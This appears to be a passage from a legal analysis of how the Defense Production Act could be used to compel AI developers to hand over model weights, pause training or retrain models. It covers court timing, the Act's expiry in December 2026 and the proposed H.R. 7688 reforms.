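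In the most detailed recent ruling on the Defense Production Act, Judge Stephen Wilson of the federal district court in Los Angeles rejected California's attempt to block the Sable order on 19 August 2026. The blog Bud's Offshore Energy quotes him as finding that the Act gives the president "substantial discretionary power to compel private industry". He also held that the order "pre-empts the enforcement of any state law" that conflicts with running the onshore pipeline, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal judge allows Sable Offshore to continue California pipeline operations*. The Justice Department had reached the same conclusion about state law in *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026), ten days before the order was issued.

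The ruling could affect an AI developer facing conflicting federal and state requirements. If a state required months of safety tests before a developer released a model, and Commerce ordered the developer to supply the model to hospitals immediately, the federal order would probably prevail. The ruling is less useful to the government against an unwilling company because, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Sable itself had asked Wright for the order. In *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States*, Goldberg (2026) cautions that the ruling will not settle the question.

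### Whether a ruling could come in time

To get a temporary restraining order, the developer must show that it will probably win the case and that, without the order, it would suffer harm a later ruling could not repair. The judge also weighs the harm to the government and the public interest. If the judge issues the order without hearing from the government, it lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period.

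The developer's strongest case for urgent relief would be over the weights, because nobody could be sure of recovering every copy afterward. It would also have very little time. A model with two trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up four trillion bytes. Over a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second, the transfer would take

4 trillion bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 3,200 seconds, or about 53 minutes.

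A restraining order issued at 4 p.m. on Wednesday could keep the weights with the developer. By 6 p.m. the government would already have them, and a court could only order it not to use or copy them. Judges can hold a hearing the same day when the stakes are high enough, and the judge in this case might look for a compromise, such as having the developer run the model for the government until the court ruled.

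The pause would almost certainly take effect before any court ruling, because the developer can save its progress and stop within minutes. It would then lose time as well as money. At $3 an hour per chip, 100,000 idle chips would cost $7.2 million a day.

If a judge lifted the directive after five days, the developer would have lost $36 million of computing time and could not recover it under the Administrative Procedure Act, which does not allow damages. Some courts treat unrecoverable losses as irreparable harm. But the judge would also have to consider what might happen if the officials were right about the model, and many judges would leave the pause in place while they heard more evidence. The 30 days could then run out before an appeals court ruled. Courts can still decide such a case if the dispute is likely to recur and would always end before it could be fully litigated, but the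 developer would already have complied for the full 30 days.

An order to retrain a model would leave more time for court review, because retraining takes weeks and a court could rule before the developer had anything to deliver.

Final decisions usually take much longer than emergency ones. In the Sable case, oil was flowing again on 14 March, the day after Wright's order, according to The Standing's *Wright invokes Defense Production Act to override California, restart Sable oil pipelines* (2026). California sued on 23 March, and Wilson's ruling came 159 days after the order. The steel companies waited 55 days in 1952, which was unusually fast for a case that reached the Supreme Court.

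### Expiry and what survives it

Title I could also expire while an order is in force. The renewal Congress passed in 2018 expired on 30 September 2025, during a standoff over government funding, and most of the Act lapsed until a funding law revived it in November and extended it to 30 January 2026. The annual defense act, passed in December 2025, extended it again to 30 September 2026.

Section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) set the current expiry date of 11 December 2026. Trump signed the funding law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Congress appears to have passed no further extension by 5 December.

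According to *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, four sections never expire: 104 (the ban on wage and price controls), 707 (protection for companies that comply with orders), 708 (voluntary agreements) and 721 (the review of foreign investment).

A lapse would affect the developer's two orders differently. Section 717(c) preserves "any contract, guarantee, commitment or other obligation" that a party entered into before the Act expired. If the developer had accepted the contract for its weights on 7 December, it would probably still have to deliver them after 11 December, although its lawyers could argue that it is not bound by a contract the government can no longer compel. The directive to pause is an allocation order, which section 717(c) does not mention, so the developer would have a good argument that it could restart its training run on 12 December. The government could still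 prosecute it for any violation before the lapse.

When the Act lapses, the government can partly fill the gap with other laws. Most of the Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War. In January 1991, shortly before the air campaign began, President George H.W. Bush signed an order that used older mobilization laws to preserve priority for military orders. One was the Selective Service Act's section on compulsory orders, which covers "articles or materials" for the armed forces. That section would work for chips, but it does not mention services, so it would be a poor basis for demanding access to a model. It also would not help with a civilian emergency, such as an attack on hospitals.

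### What H.R. 7688 would change

The main proposal for a longer renewal is a House bill, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688). Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced it in February 2026 with two Republican and two Democratic cosponsors, and the House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. The Congressional Research Service had found no matching Senate bill as of 13 August.

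| Subject | Current law | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for a Title I order | President deems it "necessary or appropriate" | President deems it "necessary" |
| Control of a material across the civilian market | Findings on scarcity and hardship | Same findings, plus a declared emergency or disaster; one year, with one extension of up to 180 days |
| Section 303 projects above the limit | Act of Congress above $50 million, unless the president waives it | Written notice to Congress above $100 million; no waiver |
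| Government shares in companies | Not mentioned | Below 15%, and only if private investors will not provide the money on reasonable terms |
| Maximum fine in section 103 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Lawsuits against the government's use of the Act | District courts | D.C. Circuit only |
| Expiry of most powers | 11 December 2026 | 30 September 2031 |

The Congressional Research Service describes the emergency condition as a limit on all of Title I, but the bill's text adds it only to section 101(b), which covers market-wide control. The president would need an emergency to ration advanced chips among all American customers, but not to send a rated order or a directive to one developer. He could declare the emergency himself, but he would have to be using the power to address it. Under Title III, declaring an emergency would no longer let him waive the usual requirements.

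Removing "or appropriate" would help a developer slightly. Courts would still defer to the president, since he would be the one who "deems" an order necessary, but the developer could point to evidence, such as Hegseth's remark to Anthropic about having many other vendors, that the government had a good alternative. The higher fine would change little, given what the general sentencing law already allows.

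The bill's rule on lawsuits could matter more. Anthropic won in a California district court and lost in the D.C. Circuit, so developers might reasonably prefer to sue in their home state. Under the bill, a developer facing a Wednesday deadline would have to ask a panel of appeals judges for an emergency stay, without a trial judge first hearing witnesses. The government could presumably still go to a district court to enforce an order. The bill does not bar a developer from arguing there that the order is unlawful, and in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) the Supreme Court held that a defendant is generally free to challenge an agency's reading of a law when the statute does not bar the challenge.

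The bill would give agencies a new power to "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the purchase of critical technologies under Title I. It takes its definition of these technologies from the foreign investment rules, which cover many export-controlled items, including advanced AI chips. Commerce might use this power to waive the rule that lets a chip owner refuse an order for something it does not supply. Commerce can already override such a refusal in a particular case, but a waiver could remove the right to refuse for a whole class of orders.

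The bill would also require officials to follow the ordinary procedure for public comment when they write regulations under the Act. The power to obtain information under Title VII would no longer depend on what the president thinks appropriate "in his discretion". Officials could not use that power to obtain sensitive personal information, which would probably prevent them from demanding users' private conversations with a chatbot.

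The bill would also make a voluntary pause somewhat quicker to arrange, because officials would no longer have to wait ten days between consulting the antitrust agencies and first approaching companies.

The bill would largely settle the dispute over whether the government can use Title III to buy shares, because Congress would be accepting that the power exists by setting conditions on its use. Few leading AI developers would meet those conditions, however, because private investors are eager to fund them. The Senate's defense bill would separately restrict Pentagon stakes, including through an oversight board and briefings, according to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* by Williams (2026).

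The bill addresses AI mainly through a new Subcommittee on Emerging Technology, which would also cover semiconductors, cryptography and other fields. The subcommittee would study how these technologies could strengthen national defense and fill gaps in supply, and report on them each year. It would have no authority to give developers orders. Another provision would require agencies that buy software with money appropriated under the Act to choose commercial off-the-shelf products where suitable ones exist. This would favor a developer's standard model over a custom one.

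In June 2026 Davidson tried to attach the bill to the annual defense authorization bill, which the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists as H.R. 8800. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) contains his proposed text. The amendment will become part of the defense bill only if the Rules Committee allows a vote on it and the House then approves it. The defense bill is a natural place for the amendment because Congress renewed the Defense Production Act through the defense acts of 2018 and 2025.

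H.R. 7688 would not resolve the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic even if Congress passed it unchanged. The bill keeps the words "performance", "capable" and "allocate" in section 101(a) without defining them. A president could still claim that they let him override usage restrictions, order a model retrained or keep a data center idle, and developers could dispute that. The bill also does not change the word "material" in section 101(b), so it would not settle whether that section's limits, including the new emergency condition, apply to services such as access to a model.
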